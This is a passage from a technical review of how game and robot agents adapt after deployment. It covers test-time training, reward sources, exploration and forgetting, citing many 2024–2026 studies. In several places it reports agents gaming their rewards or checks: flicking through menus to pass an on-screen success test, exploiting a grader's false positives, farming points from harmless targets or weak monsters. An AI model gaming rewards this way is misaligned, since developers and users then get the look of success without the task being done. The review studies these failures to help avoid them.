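A new field of view or camera position shifts and stretches the whole picture. Yang, Ze and Xu (2023), in *MoVie*, adapted policies to such changes using a dynamics model, a network $d$ that predicts the next features from the current features and the action. Their policies already had one because they used it for planning. During use, MoVie freezes $d$ and updates only the encoder:

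$$L_{\text{view}}=\big\|d(E(o_t),a_t)-E(o_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

The frozen model describes how features change under the original camera, so the encoder lowers the loss by turning pictures from the new camera into features that change in the same way. To make this easier, MoVie adds two small blocks near the encoder's input that can shift, rotate, scale or shear the picture. It makes 32 updates per time step, drawing on up to 256 stored observations, and needs no special preparation during training.

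Across four kinds of camera change, average success rose from 28% to 52% on tasks with a robot arm and from 21% to 53% with a robot hand. The easiest change for the arm was in field of view, where success rose from 34% to 75%. With a shaking camera, it rose only from 42% to 45%, presumably because one correction can't fit a view that keeps changing at random. Success fell on some tasks. A version that predicted actions, much like PAD, left the arm's success at 32% and did worse than the frozen policy on the simulated bodies.

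This approach depends on the dynamics staying the same. If a patch changes both the camera and gravity, the frozen model gives the wrong target, and the encoder may distort the picture so that the new motion looks like the old.

### Recent tests on robot policies

Vision-language-action policies map images and a written instruction to robot movements. Many of them learn by imitation, so they resemble the game policies discussed here more than PAD's agents do. Several methods from 2026 adapt these policies with different training signals.

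*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) presents SALT, which updates a policy using the actions left over from its previous prediction. If a policy predicts ten actions and executes five before predicting again, the remaining five cover the same moments as the first five of the new prediction. If the lights go out between the two predictions, the leftover actions were predicted from a clear image, so they can serve as a target for the policy's output in the dark. SALT then repeats this with the updated policy's leftover actions. A separate test determines when the updates begin. An agent that starts in the dark has no clear image to learn from. SALT also can't correct a plan that was wrong before the lights went out, because the target is the policy's own prediction.

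*Juno* (2026) updates the policy between runs. The policy first collects 40 runs in the new conditions, trains on them without a reward, and is frozen again for the test. On a real robot arm, success rose from 40% to 65% with image noise and from 55% to 70% under changing light. In simulation with no shift, it rose from 68.5% to 72.7%, so part of the gain under shifted conditions may come from extra practice. A game developer could do something similar by letting the agent play in a new region and updating it before the next session.

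Other methods try to limit the damage a bad update can do. *TTT-VLA* (2026) leaves the policy's weights unchanged and adjusts only a latent prompt, a list of learned numbers fed to the policy with its ordinary input. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps each candidate update separate from the live policy and adopts it only if later observations support it. Even so, its reported gains depended on the task and the robot. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates a policy during use, but it uses a reward.

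### Adapting a model used for planning

Much of the clearest recent evidence comes from systems that solve control tasks, such as pushing a block or steering through a maze, by planning with a learned model, rather than from imitation policies or game agents. An encoder turns images into features, and a predictor estimates how each possible action would change them. The planner simulates many action sequences, chooses the one with the best predicted result, carries out its first few actions and plans again. After each action, the system receives the actual next image, so acting automatically produces training examples for the predictor. An imitation policy has no such predictor unless a developer adds one, but the experiments show what this kind of data can correct.

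*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) takes one gradient step after each executed group of actions, using the five most recent examples, and restores the original weights at the end of every episode (one attempt at a task). This nearly doubled the success rate on block shapes missing from the training data. It also helped a model trained on just 1,000 recordings of one shape, whose success rate on familiar shapes rose from 28.1% to 60.8%. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached only 43.5%.

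The gains were modest when the researchers painted either the movable block or the fixed T-shaped reference marker red. The model had probably relied on color to tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that light updates may not be enough if the new environment requires features the model never learned in its original training.

#### Changed dynamics and a control without a shift

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied lasting changes to the dynamics, such as rotating each movement command by 90 degrees, as if pressing "up" moved the character sideways. They froze the encoder and updated the predictor over 500 episodes without resetting it. The planner needs no reward during use, but it evaluates predicted states with a network that learned the task's score beforehand.

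Across eight such changes, the mean best score rose from 0.267 for the frozen model to 0.678 for the adapted model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score is the highest of ten evaluations, which favors the adapted model a little, but its score still averaged 0.571 over all 500 episodes. Its error in predicting several steps ahead fell by 83% on average.

To test whether extra training alone would explain the gains under changed dynamics, the researchers also ran the updates for 500 episodes with the original dynamics. The mean best score was 0.679 for the frozen model and 0.691 after continued training, while the average over the episodes dipped slightly to 0.676. The gains therefore seem to come from learning the change. Some individual scores changed more than the mean did. The block-pushing score rose from 0.268 to 0.360, while Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, fell from 0.9995 to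 0.952, which shows that updating a model that already works almost perfectly can make it worse.

For the three tasks with 50-step episodes, 500 episodes take 25,000 steps, or about 21 minutes at 20 decisions per second. That is short compared with a long game, but the agent got 500 fresh attempts at the same task under one fixed change. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a series of changes or a return to the old dynamics.

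### Is adaptation mainly a constant correction?

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, investigated what AdaJEPA's updates actually change. At each planning step in the block-pushing task, they reset the simulator to the same state and tried nine groups of actions. For each group $a$, they compared the predicted features $\hat z(a)$ with the true result $z^+(a)$ and divided the error into two parts:

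$$\hat z(a)-z^+(a)=b+d(a).$$

The offset $b$ is the average error over all nine groups, and $d(a)$ is each group's error minus that average. Depending on the block's shape, the offset made up 43% to 79% of the frozen model's squared error.

An equal error for every action can make the planner choose the wrong one, even though the differences between actions stay intact, because the planner compares predictions with a goal. Suppose the goal is at position 10 and every prediction is 2 too high. An action that really ends at 8 is predicted to end at 10, so the planner chooses it over the action that really reaches the goal. Subtracting 2 from every prediction solves the problem.

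To test how much of AdaJEPA's benefit comes from such a correction, the researchers used a version that updates only the predictor. After each update, they measured the average change in its predictions across many actions. They then removed this common shift from the adapted model, or added it alone to the frozen one:

| Model used for planning | Familiar T-shaped block | New I-shaped block |
|---|---|---|
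| Frozen | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| Adapted | 82.7% | 47.3% |
| Adapted, without the common shift | 47.3% | 22.7% |
| Frozen, plus only the common shift | 76.7% | 48.0% |

The shift alone recovered 91% of the average gain, and without it the gain disappeared. The shift is the same for every action but can change over time, because the researchers recomputed it after every update. They tested this on only two shapes with one planner, so the percentage may differ elsewhere.

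On the new shape, AdaJEPA's updates cut the squared offset by 54% but the error specific to each action by only 7%. A separate learner that kept its weights cut the action-specific error by 18% after 100 episodes. This makes sense because an agent sees the result of only one action in each situation, so it needs many situations to learn how actions differ. A few minutes in a new region may be enough to recalibrate a model, but learning new rules takes much more experience.

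### Which layers, how often, and when to reset

The systems make different choices:

| System | What it updates | How often | What it keeps between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | Encoder and auxiliary head | Once per step | Nothing |
| AdaJEPA | Last layers of the encoder and predictor | Once per plan | Nothing |
| JEPA-TTT | Whole predictor | At most once per plan | All updates |
| sft-JEPA (Niu and colleagues) | Last block of the predictor, plus small added weights throughout it | Five steps per plan, plus two per episode | Only the added weights |

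Which layers to update depends on where the mismatch is. In AdaJEPA's experiments, updating only the predictor was enough for new block shapes but less effective for visual changes, where the encoder's features were also wrong. In unfamiliar mazes, updating the last layers of both the encoder and the predictor raised success from 53% to 66%, and updating the predictor's first block instead of its last raised it to 79%. For a game, these results suggest updating the encoder after a change of lighting but leaving it fixed after a change of rules, so that training can't mask the new rules by distorting the encoder's features.

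More updates help only up to a point. When Niu and colleagues gave AdaJEPA five gradient steps per plan instead of one, its average success on the block tasks rose by 3 to 7 points, depending on the planner. With seven steps, success was lower than with five in three of four comparisons. Updates also take time. AdaJEPA's single step added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per plan on a high-end graphics processor, and a game agent making 20 decisions per second has only 0.05 seconds for each. The agent could update less often or run the updates in parallel with play.

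Whether to reset is the hardest choice, because the evidence seems to conflict. In a matched comparison by Zhang and colleagues, keeping the predictor's weights gave a mean best score of 0.729, while resetting them every episode gave 0.289. Niu and colleagues found that resetting worked better for their quick updates on the block tasks. Never resetting lowered average success by 10.5 points with one planner and 11.3 with the other, and by 16.1 and 15.7 points in the full sft-JEPA system. With longer episodes on one shape, the loss grew from 10.7 points in the first 50 episodes to 24.0 in the third 50. The direction of a correction from the previous episode was almost useless for the next, because the block and the agent were in different places.

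The results probably differ because Zhang's dynamics changed once and then stayed fixed, so each episode added evidence about the same rule, whereas the block tasks kept the same shape but required new corrections for new positions. Niu and colleagues also found an exception in their own mazes, where never resetting improved results on new layouts. The mazes alternated among only five layouts, so each came back about 30 times.

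Their sft-JEPA therefore combines a fast learner, which makes quick corrections and resets after each episode, with a slow learner, which makes small updates from all past episodes and keeps them. The researchers tested the parts on a robot puzzle. They rotated the arm's commands, either by the same 60 degrees every time or by a new angle in each episode. In the second case, they also simulated a worn arm.

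| Learner | Fixed rotation | New rotation each episode, worn arm |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Fast only, reset | 40.0% | 29.3% |
| Slow only, kept | 40.7% | 14.7% |
| Both | 50.0% | 30.7% |

A ten-hour game isn't divided into short episodes, so a developer has to decide what counts as one. A reasonable starting point is to discard quick visual corrections when the agent leaves a region or loads a save, and to keep slower updates that have helped in several places since a patch. Kept updates can also damage older skills, as in reward-based learning, so the original weights should stay on disk for the software to restore if progress stalls after an update.

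## Learning from reward, preferences or the agent's own judgment

An auxiliary loss can't teach an agent new actions, such as lighting a torch. The agent needs reinforcement learning for those, with a reward that measures how well each attempt went.

In a simple version called REINFORCE, the agent plays a complete attempt, and the training program then takes a gradient step on

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-R\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t}),$$

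where $R$ is the attempt's total reward. Apart from the factor $R$, this is the behavior cloning loss with the agent's own actions in place of a player's. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the agent imitates its own successes and learns nothing from the other attempts. The method therefore depends on a trustworthy $R$ and on at least some attempts succeeding.

### Where the reward comes from

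| Source | Cost | Delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score or on-screen messages | Very low per attempt, but someone may have to write a check for each task | None once the event occurs, but it may take hours to occur | Points can come without progress |
| Human preferences between attempts | A person's time for every comparison | Until someone has watched the recordings | People make mistakes and disagree |
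| Reward model trained on preferences | Some comparisons at the start, then little | Until the attempt ends | The model can learn a coincidence in the comparisons |
| General model that grades recordings | One model call per attempt | Until the attempt ends | The model can report success too early |

Even a game's own messages can register success by accident. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) used software that reads on-screen text to detect success in commercial games. For many tasks, the text now has to stay visible for several seconds, because an agent could otherwise pass just by flicking through menus.

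A grader that wrongly reports success can do more damage. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, cut robot demonstrations short at every possible point and asked a vision-language model whether each clip showed a completed task. When the task was to pick up a can and put it in place, the model wrongly labelled 26.1% of the unfinished clips as complete. On an assembly task, a policy that learned from such a grader collected more and more predicted reward but never completed the task.

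False positives matter most when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the grader recognizes all ten but also approves 26.1% of the failures. It then rewards 258 failures, so about 96% of the rewards reinforce the wrong behavior. (The rate for real failures could differ, because the clips came from successful demonstrations.)

Gumbsch's team had a second model rewrite the grader's instructions using three demonstrations. False positives on the can task fell to zero, but this was measured on the same clips used for the rewriting, and the grader now recognized only 68.8% of true successes. This trade-off is usually worthwhile because a missed success wastes an attempt, while a false positive trains the policy on a failure. *VLAW* (2026), a robot-learning method, takes a simpler approach, accepting a "yes" only if the grader gives it a probability above 0.8.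 This also greatly reduced false positives.

### When no attempt succeeds

A perfect reward is useless if the agent never earns it. As in the earlier cave example, a policy that has reverted to the average action frequencies and samples every decision independently will almost never attack many times in a row. Even if clearing a rockfall takes only ten attacks, or half a second of holding the key, the chance that the next ten decisions are all attacks is

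$$0.02^{10}\approx 10^{-17}.$$

At 20 decisions per second, the first success would take about 160 million years on average. Until then, $R$ is zero in every attempt, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. If the agent instead chose uniformly among the five actions and stayed in front of the rock, the first success would take about a week on average.

#### Holding an action

The simplest remedy is to change how the agent explores. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) note in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that when an agent explores randomly at each step, its chance of moving consistently in one direction shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Their agents sometimes pick a random action and repeat it for a random time. Suppose the cave agent draws actions at their usual frequencies but holds each one for 1 to 20 decisions, all equally likely. Attack comes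 up in 2% of draws and lasts long enough in 55% of those, so the first success takes about 48 seconds on average if the agent stays within reach of the rock.

This works less well when a task needs several different actions in the right order. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that drawing durations from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, and that choosing them based on the state's novelty worked better.

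#### Starting near the goal

Savestates can break a long sequence into short ones. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates this with a walk along a cliff, where each of $N$ steps has one right action and one wrong action that sends the agent back to the start. Random play needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the reward at the end. If the agent instead starts one step from the end, learns that step, then starts two steps from the end and so on, the total grows only as $N^2$. For $N=20$, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million.

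In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, random actions earn the first reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded one 15-minute demonstration that scored 71,500, then started the agent near the end of that demonstration. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point on, they moved the starting point earlier. The final agent played from the beginning of the game and scored 74,500.

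Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and the resulting policy was fragile. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much less well on *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

In the cave, the reverted policy would have a 2% chance of success on its next decision if it started from a savestate taken after nine of the ten attacks. A developer without savestates could use a denser reward, such as a point for every hit on the rockfall. The agent might then keep hitting harmless rocks for points, so the reward should cover only rocks that block the route.

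### Using demonstrations during play

A few demonstrations can also supply the missing action directly. Malato and Hautamäki (2024), in *Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies*, combine a policy with a search through expert recordings, without changing any weights or using a reward. At each decision, their method, Bayesian online adaptation (BOA), finds the $k$ recorded moments most similar to the current one and counts how often the expert chose each action $a$ in them. With $c_a$ for that count, it computes

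$$\alpha_a=k\,\pi_\theta(a\mid o)+c_a.$$

These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of action probabilities. The program draws one such set and then draws the action from it. The $\alpha_a$ add up to $2k$, so the average probability of an action is

$$\frac{\alpha_a}{2k}=\frac12\left(\pi_\theta(a\mid o)+\frac{c_a}{k}\right),$$

which is halfway between the policy's own probability and the action's share of the retrieved moments. If the expert attacked in eight of ten retrieved moments at the rockfall, the probability of attacking rises from 2% to 41%, and the average wait for ten attacks in a row drops to about ten minutes.

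Malato and Hautamäki tested BOA on ten tasks in MiniWorld, a set of simple 3D environments, with 20 demonstrations per task. Most tasks involved finding a red box in rooms or mazes, while others involved collecting health kits to stay alive or placing a yellow box next to a red one. BOA adapted policies trained with behavior cloning and policies trained with GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can't easily distinguish its play from the expert's.

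The adapted agents matched or beat the original policies on every task, and adaptation generally helped even where the original policy had failed completely. In a four-room environment, for example, the cloned policy often got stuck repeating one action. With BOA, it explored and headed for the red box when the box came into view, though it still couldn't get through doors.

The two clear exceptions were a T-shaped maze and the two-box task, where the cloned policy with BOA stayed near zero, with success rates of 9% and 3% even at the best setting of $k$. The researchers suspect that the cloned policy had failed completely there and was too confident in its choices. The formula supports this explanation, because if a policy gives "forward" a probability of 100%, BOA can't lower it below 50% on average, whatever the demonstrations contain. GAIL's probabilities are usually less extreme, and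 with BOA it reached 23% and 10% on the same tasks.

A method called ZIP, which copies sequences of actions from similar recorded situations and ignores the policy, did well on every task except the two-box task and often beat BOA. This suggests that using a failed policy can be worse than using none if relevant demonstrations exist. Both methods help when a policy has learned poorly from its recordings, but they still need those demonstrations. In a cave nobody has recorded, the search can only return play from the surface. However, a developer can add recordings without retraining, and searching 150 of them took about 6 milliseconds.

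### A cloned agent in *Bleeding Edge*

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) combined recordings, preferences and reward in *Bleeding Edge*, a commercial team combat game with thirteen visually customizable characters. They cloned a policy from 9,875 hours of play with all the characters, then tested it with only one, Ninja. The agent had to run from a random starting point to one of three jumppads, which launch players onto the main island. A good player can reach a jumppad in about ten seconds.

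The agent reached a jumppad in 56% of attempts. Jelley and colleagues attribute the failures to distribution shift, including the difference in characters. Test runs also began with an empty history, while the recordings included an opening animation and earlier play.

Fine-tuning on 300 successful recordings with Ninja raised the rate to 89%. But those recordings also contained only direct runs to a jumppad, so the gain doesn't show how much of the original failure came from the characters' appearance.

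A network trained on the 300 recordings alone gives some informal support to the idea of reversion. When it missed a jumppad, it kept running into the wall behind the pad. According to the researchers, it had never seen that view, and "forward" was the most likely action. The policy with broad earlier training often turned around instead.

#### From comparisons to reward

The next aim was to make the agent choose one particular jumppad. The researchers recorded 2,400 of its runs, of which 1,000 were for training. A program stood in for a human judge. It ranked runs to the wanted jumppad first, runs to another jumppad second and failures last, with shorter runs ahead of longer ones in each group. A reward model $\hat r$ then learned from pairs of runs by minimizing

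$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\tau_w)-\hat r(\tau_l)\big),$$

where $\tau_w$ is the preferred run, $\tau_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. If the preferred run scores 2 points higher, for example, the model predicts the preference with 88% confidence. About 100 comparisons were enough to predict more than 90% of preferences between new runs. The researchers estimate that a person could label that many in under an hour, though a person's labels would contain more errors than the program's.

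They then cloned the 20% of training runs with the highest predicted reward and continued with REINFORCE for 9,600 attempts, or about a day of real-time play. The final agents reached the wanted jumppad, left or right, nearly every time. So training on the recordings of Ninja had already restored most of the lost ability to reach any jumppad. The agent then learned from the preferences which one to choose, and this training also removed most of the remaining failures.

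The right jumppad posed a milder form of the cave problem. Without cloning the best runs, the agent's success rate there reached only about 40% after a day. Only 1% of the earlier runs that reached this jumppad had started on the right, so the agent hardly ever earned the reward in the half of its attempts that began there. Fine-tuning had made the agent more reliable but less varied, which left it fewer successes to learn from.

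A version of the reward model that used random image features instead of the agent's own got worse at judging runs to the right jumppad as it received more comparisons. Its accuracy fell to about 20%, probably because it had learned to prefer short runs from the starting point where most of the successes began.

### SIMA 2 practices in a new game

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent built on a Gemini model. It learned mainly from human play and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. To improve in a game missing from that training, it practices with two other Gemini models:

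1. A task setter looks at the current situation and proposes something the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A separate model watches the recording and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score depends on completing the task and on avoiding unnecessary actions.
4. The researchers train the agent on the scored attempts and repeat the process.

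They had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

The main test was *ASKA*, a Viking survival game. The SIMA Team first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. The original agent passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed them all and scored higher on average than experienced human players. However, the same model supplied the training reward and scored the results, so part of the gain could come from the agent learning what that model scores highly.

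A second experiment is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself. The task setter focused the practice tasks on the agent's weak skills, including using *ASKA*'s unusual crafting menu. When people then gave the trained agent instructions, it got much further through the game's technology tree than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

Some of the learning also carried over to new places. In photorealistic worlds generated by the model Genie 3, SIMA 2 practiced in urban scenes and improved on nearly all of its practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher on most tasks in natural scenes where it hadn't practiced, though these scores again came from the Gemini grader.

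None of this learning happens during a run. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes saving the agent's experience to train later versions. An agent stuck in a cave would therefore stay stuck for the rest of that run, but the next version might get out. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that SIMA 2 has a short memory and struggles with very long tasks, so its success on short tasks in *ASKA* doesn't imply that it could finish a ten-hour game.

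### Should a deployed agent keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many agents should never stop learning after release. They limit the claim to what they call measurable deployment, where the agent can't realistically reach the best possible policy but still receives a reward it can trust. They identify four sources of change, each of which has an equivalent in games:

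- **The agent's own actions.** An agent that attacks a villager may face a hostile village afterwards.
- **Changes in the environment's dynamics.** A patch shortens the character's jump.
- **Changing goals.** The developer now wants the agent to explore instead of finishing quickly.
- **New situations.** The agent enters a biome that its training didn't include.

Their own experiment is a small simulation in which an agent must keep a rod upright while rust stiffens its joint. The researchers saved a frozen copy of the learning agent every 30,000 steps. The copies failed as the rust built up, while the agent that kept learning kept the rod upright. Without rust, the later copies did just as well as the learning agent, so the benefit of continued learning came from tracking the change.

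They also cite two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, updates its policy every 1.5 to 2 hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learns from completed matches and brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue.

These methods need a lot of feedback, which is a serious objection to using them in games. Cursor Tab gets plenty because it handles over 400 million requests a day, but a ten-hour game might bring only a few dozen completed quests. The *Bleeding Edge* agent needed thousands of attempts to perfect a ten-second run.

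Exploration can also do lasting harm, just as a harness's probes can. In an online game, other people bear the consequences.

The third objection is that an agent that keeps updating its weights may no longer behave as it did when it was tested. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments that alternated between policies before the full release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't a safe alternative, because its performance also drifts from the test results as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Their reply is convincing for an online game with frequent patches, but weaker for a single-player game that stays the same, since Lumine 2 finished several of those with fixed weights.

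The two sides partly agree. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, and object mainly when people, not the agent, decide when it happens. Even Cursor Tab learns in batches, though very frequent ones. For a long game, a sensible compromise is to train a copy of the agent between sessions, test it from savestates in both old and new regions, and replace the live version only if the copy does better. The test includes old regions because training on the caves can erase skills the agent needs on the surface. This arrangement can't help a run already in progress when a patch arrives, so during that run the agent still depends on its harness or on quick updates that need no reward.

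## Keeping old skills and the capacity to learn

Training an agent on the caves can damage its play on the surface because the same weights produce its actions in both places. This matters even if the developer only wants the agent to finish the game, since the route beyond the caves may lead back to the surface.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a game's situations into CLOSE states, which the agent meets soon after the start, and FAR states, which it can reach only by getting through the CLOSE ones. Early in training, the agent sees almost only CLOSE states. Learning from them changes weights that the agent also uses in FAR states, and it gets almost no experience there to correct any harm. By the time it reaches the FAR states, it may have lost the skills it had for them.

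This can happen in two ways. In a state coverage gap, the pre-trained policy plays well in FAR but badly in CLOSE, like a surface player who starts at the mouth of a cave. In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and plays decently everywhere. But its errors compound, so it rarely reaches FAR, and its play there gets worse while training corrects the errors in CLOSE.

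### How practice in one place changes play in another

AppleRetrieval, a toy game from the same paper, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. Its only input is a number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way back. It steps right with probability $\sigma(wo+b)$, where $\sigma$ turns the score $wo+b$ into a probability. Before fine-tuning, the agent has learned only the way back, so the way out is CLOSE and the way back is FAR.

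An update that makes "right" more likely on the way out changes $w$ by $-\eta c$ and $b$ by $\eta$, for some small $\eta$. The scores for stepping right then change by

$$\Delta_{\text{out}}=\eta(1+c^2),\qquad \Delta_{\text{back}}=\eta(1-c^2).$$

If $c$ is less than 1, practice on the way out also makes the agent more likely to step right on the way back, when it should step left. For example, suppose $c=0.5$ and an agent starting from zero weights has learned to step left 95% of the time on the way back. After it learns to step right 95% of the time on the way out, it steps left only 53% of the time on the way back, so it mostly wanders. With $c=2$, the same practice would have made the return more reliable.

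When Wołczyk and colleagues ran the game, forgetting was indeed worse for small $c$. It was also worse when the apple was farther away, because the agent took longer to reach it and start practicing the return.

### Rehearsal, kickstarting and weight penalties

The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the reinforcement learning loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be a frozen copy of the pre-trained policy and $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training. Rehearsal uses a store $B$ of screens from the earlier training:

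$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rehearsal}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim B}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o))\big].$$

Kickstarting uses the screens that the learner itself now reaches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kickstarting}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o))\big].$$

The formulas differ only in where the screens come from, but this turns out to matter a great deal.

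Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old policy's action probabilities depend on weight $i$. Moving a weight with $F_i=100$ by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving one with $F_i=0.01$ by 10, so training mostly changes weights that had little effect on the old policy.

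### The experiments

#### NetHack

*NetHack* is a game that generates a new dungeon for every run, and death ends the run. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a policy cloned from AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, using 115 billion of its transitions. The cloned policy averaged 5,218 points with the Human Monk character, but unlike AutoAscend, it rarely left the first dungeon level. This is an imperfect cloning gap, in which the first level is CLOSE and the deeper levels are FAR.

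The researchers then continued training with a version of PPO, using increases in the game's score as the reward:

| Further training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| With EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With rehearsal | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |
| New network, no pre-training | 776 | 1.06 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the cloned policy's score by nearly 90%, leaving it slightly worse than a network trained from scratch. The penalties weren't the only difference between the runs, because the researchers also switched off a bonus for varied actions when they used a retention method. The kickstarted agent's scores also varied widely, from around 1,000 in many runs to as much as 50,000 in some.

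To test skills the agents rarely got to use, the researchers loaded 200 savestates from the points where AutoAscend first reached a given level. One such level was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that earns no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. Rehearsal preserved the skill because the stored games included the puzzle. Kickstarting, which scored higher, struggled to preserve it because the agent's own early games never got that far.

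#### Montezuma's Revenge

To study a state coverage gap, Wołczyk and colleagues pre-trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* from Room 7 onward, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. They repeatedly tested it in Room 7 during fine-tuning. With plain fine-tuning, its success there dropped considerably. Its success began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching the room again, but never returned to its old level.

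Rehearsal on more than 500 recorded runs kept success in Room 7 close to the pre-trained policy's level and led to a higher score in the whole game. EWC also preserved the skill, but its overall score leveled off lower. In a variant where pre-training started at Room 14, rehearsal didn't prevent the initial drop in that room.

#### A robot with four tasks

A simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one run. The pre-trained policy could do the last two stages perfectly but not the first two. With rehearsal, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time, which would be about 95% per stage if the stages were independent. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch.

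Rehearsal normally used a store of 10,000 old examples, but 100 were enough to maintain good performance after a larger initial drop. Bigger networks didn't reliably forget less.

The most informative test moved the two familiar tasks to the start of the sequence. Plain fine-tuning then kept the old skills and did as well as the retention methods. Since the tasks were the same, the forgetting seems to have come from the long stretch of training without practice of the old skills.

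These results seem to conflict with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But that finding is relative, and it comes from language models and robotic foundation models. It doesn't imply that a game policy needs no help retaining old skills, and it suggests that cloning new cave recordings alone could cause even more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. DAgger avoids this problem because it retrains on all the earlier data, which is a form of rehearsal.

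### Kickstarting in the cave

Kickstarting failed completely in *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot task. It trains the learner to match the old policy in the states the learner currently visits, but in those experiments the old policy had never trained in these states.

The cave shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every training run begins at the cave mouth and the route later returns to the surface. The cloned policy plays well on the surface, but in the cave it has reverted to its average frequencies, with forward at 60% and attack at 2%. A rockfall blocks the way, and each attack on it earns one point. If $q$ is the learner's new set of action probabilities at the rockfall, kickstarting makes it maximize

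$$q(\text{attack})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,q).$$

The best it can do depends on the weight of the penalty:

| Kickstarting weight $\lambda$ | Best probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 4% |

At 52%, ten attacks in a row happen about once in 700 tries. More training can't improve this because the probabilities are already optimal for the combined objective.

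Rehearsal on surface screens does not penalize attacking in the cave. If the network can tell the two places apart, it can learn to attack every time at the rockfall and still play as before on the surface. The rehearsal store must either leave out the one hour of cave recordings or use the player's actions as the target for those screens. Otherwise, training will rehearse the old policy's mistakes in the cave. The store must also leave out recordings that a patch has made wrong.

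In *NetHack*, the cloned policy imitated a good player fairly well in the states the learner visited, so staying close to it did little harm. The kickstarting weight also started at 0.5 and halved about every 35,000 training steps, which gave the learner increasing freedom. In the cave, fading the weight would eventually allow the attacks, but it might also remove the protection before the agent returned to the surface. A developer could instead apply kickstarting only on screens with a low novelty score, where the old policy is more likely to be right.

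### NetHack since then

Agents have since gone far beyond 10,000 points in *NetHack*, mostly by other means. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 30 billion frames. A high-level controller chose among policies with different rewards, and these agents clearly beat those without this hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) let the controller mix rewards and trained for 40 billion steps. Their agent regularly visited both early branches of the dungeon and found the entrance to Sokoban about twice as often as the next best method.

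Matthews and colleagues rewarded the agent for revealing new parts of the map, because an agent can keep raising its score by killing weak monsters on the first level. The scores above are open to the same criticism, although Wołczyk's kickstarted agent also explored more and reached deeper levels than the others.

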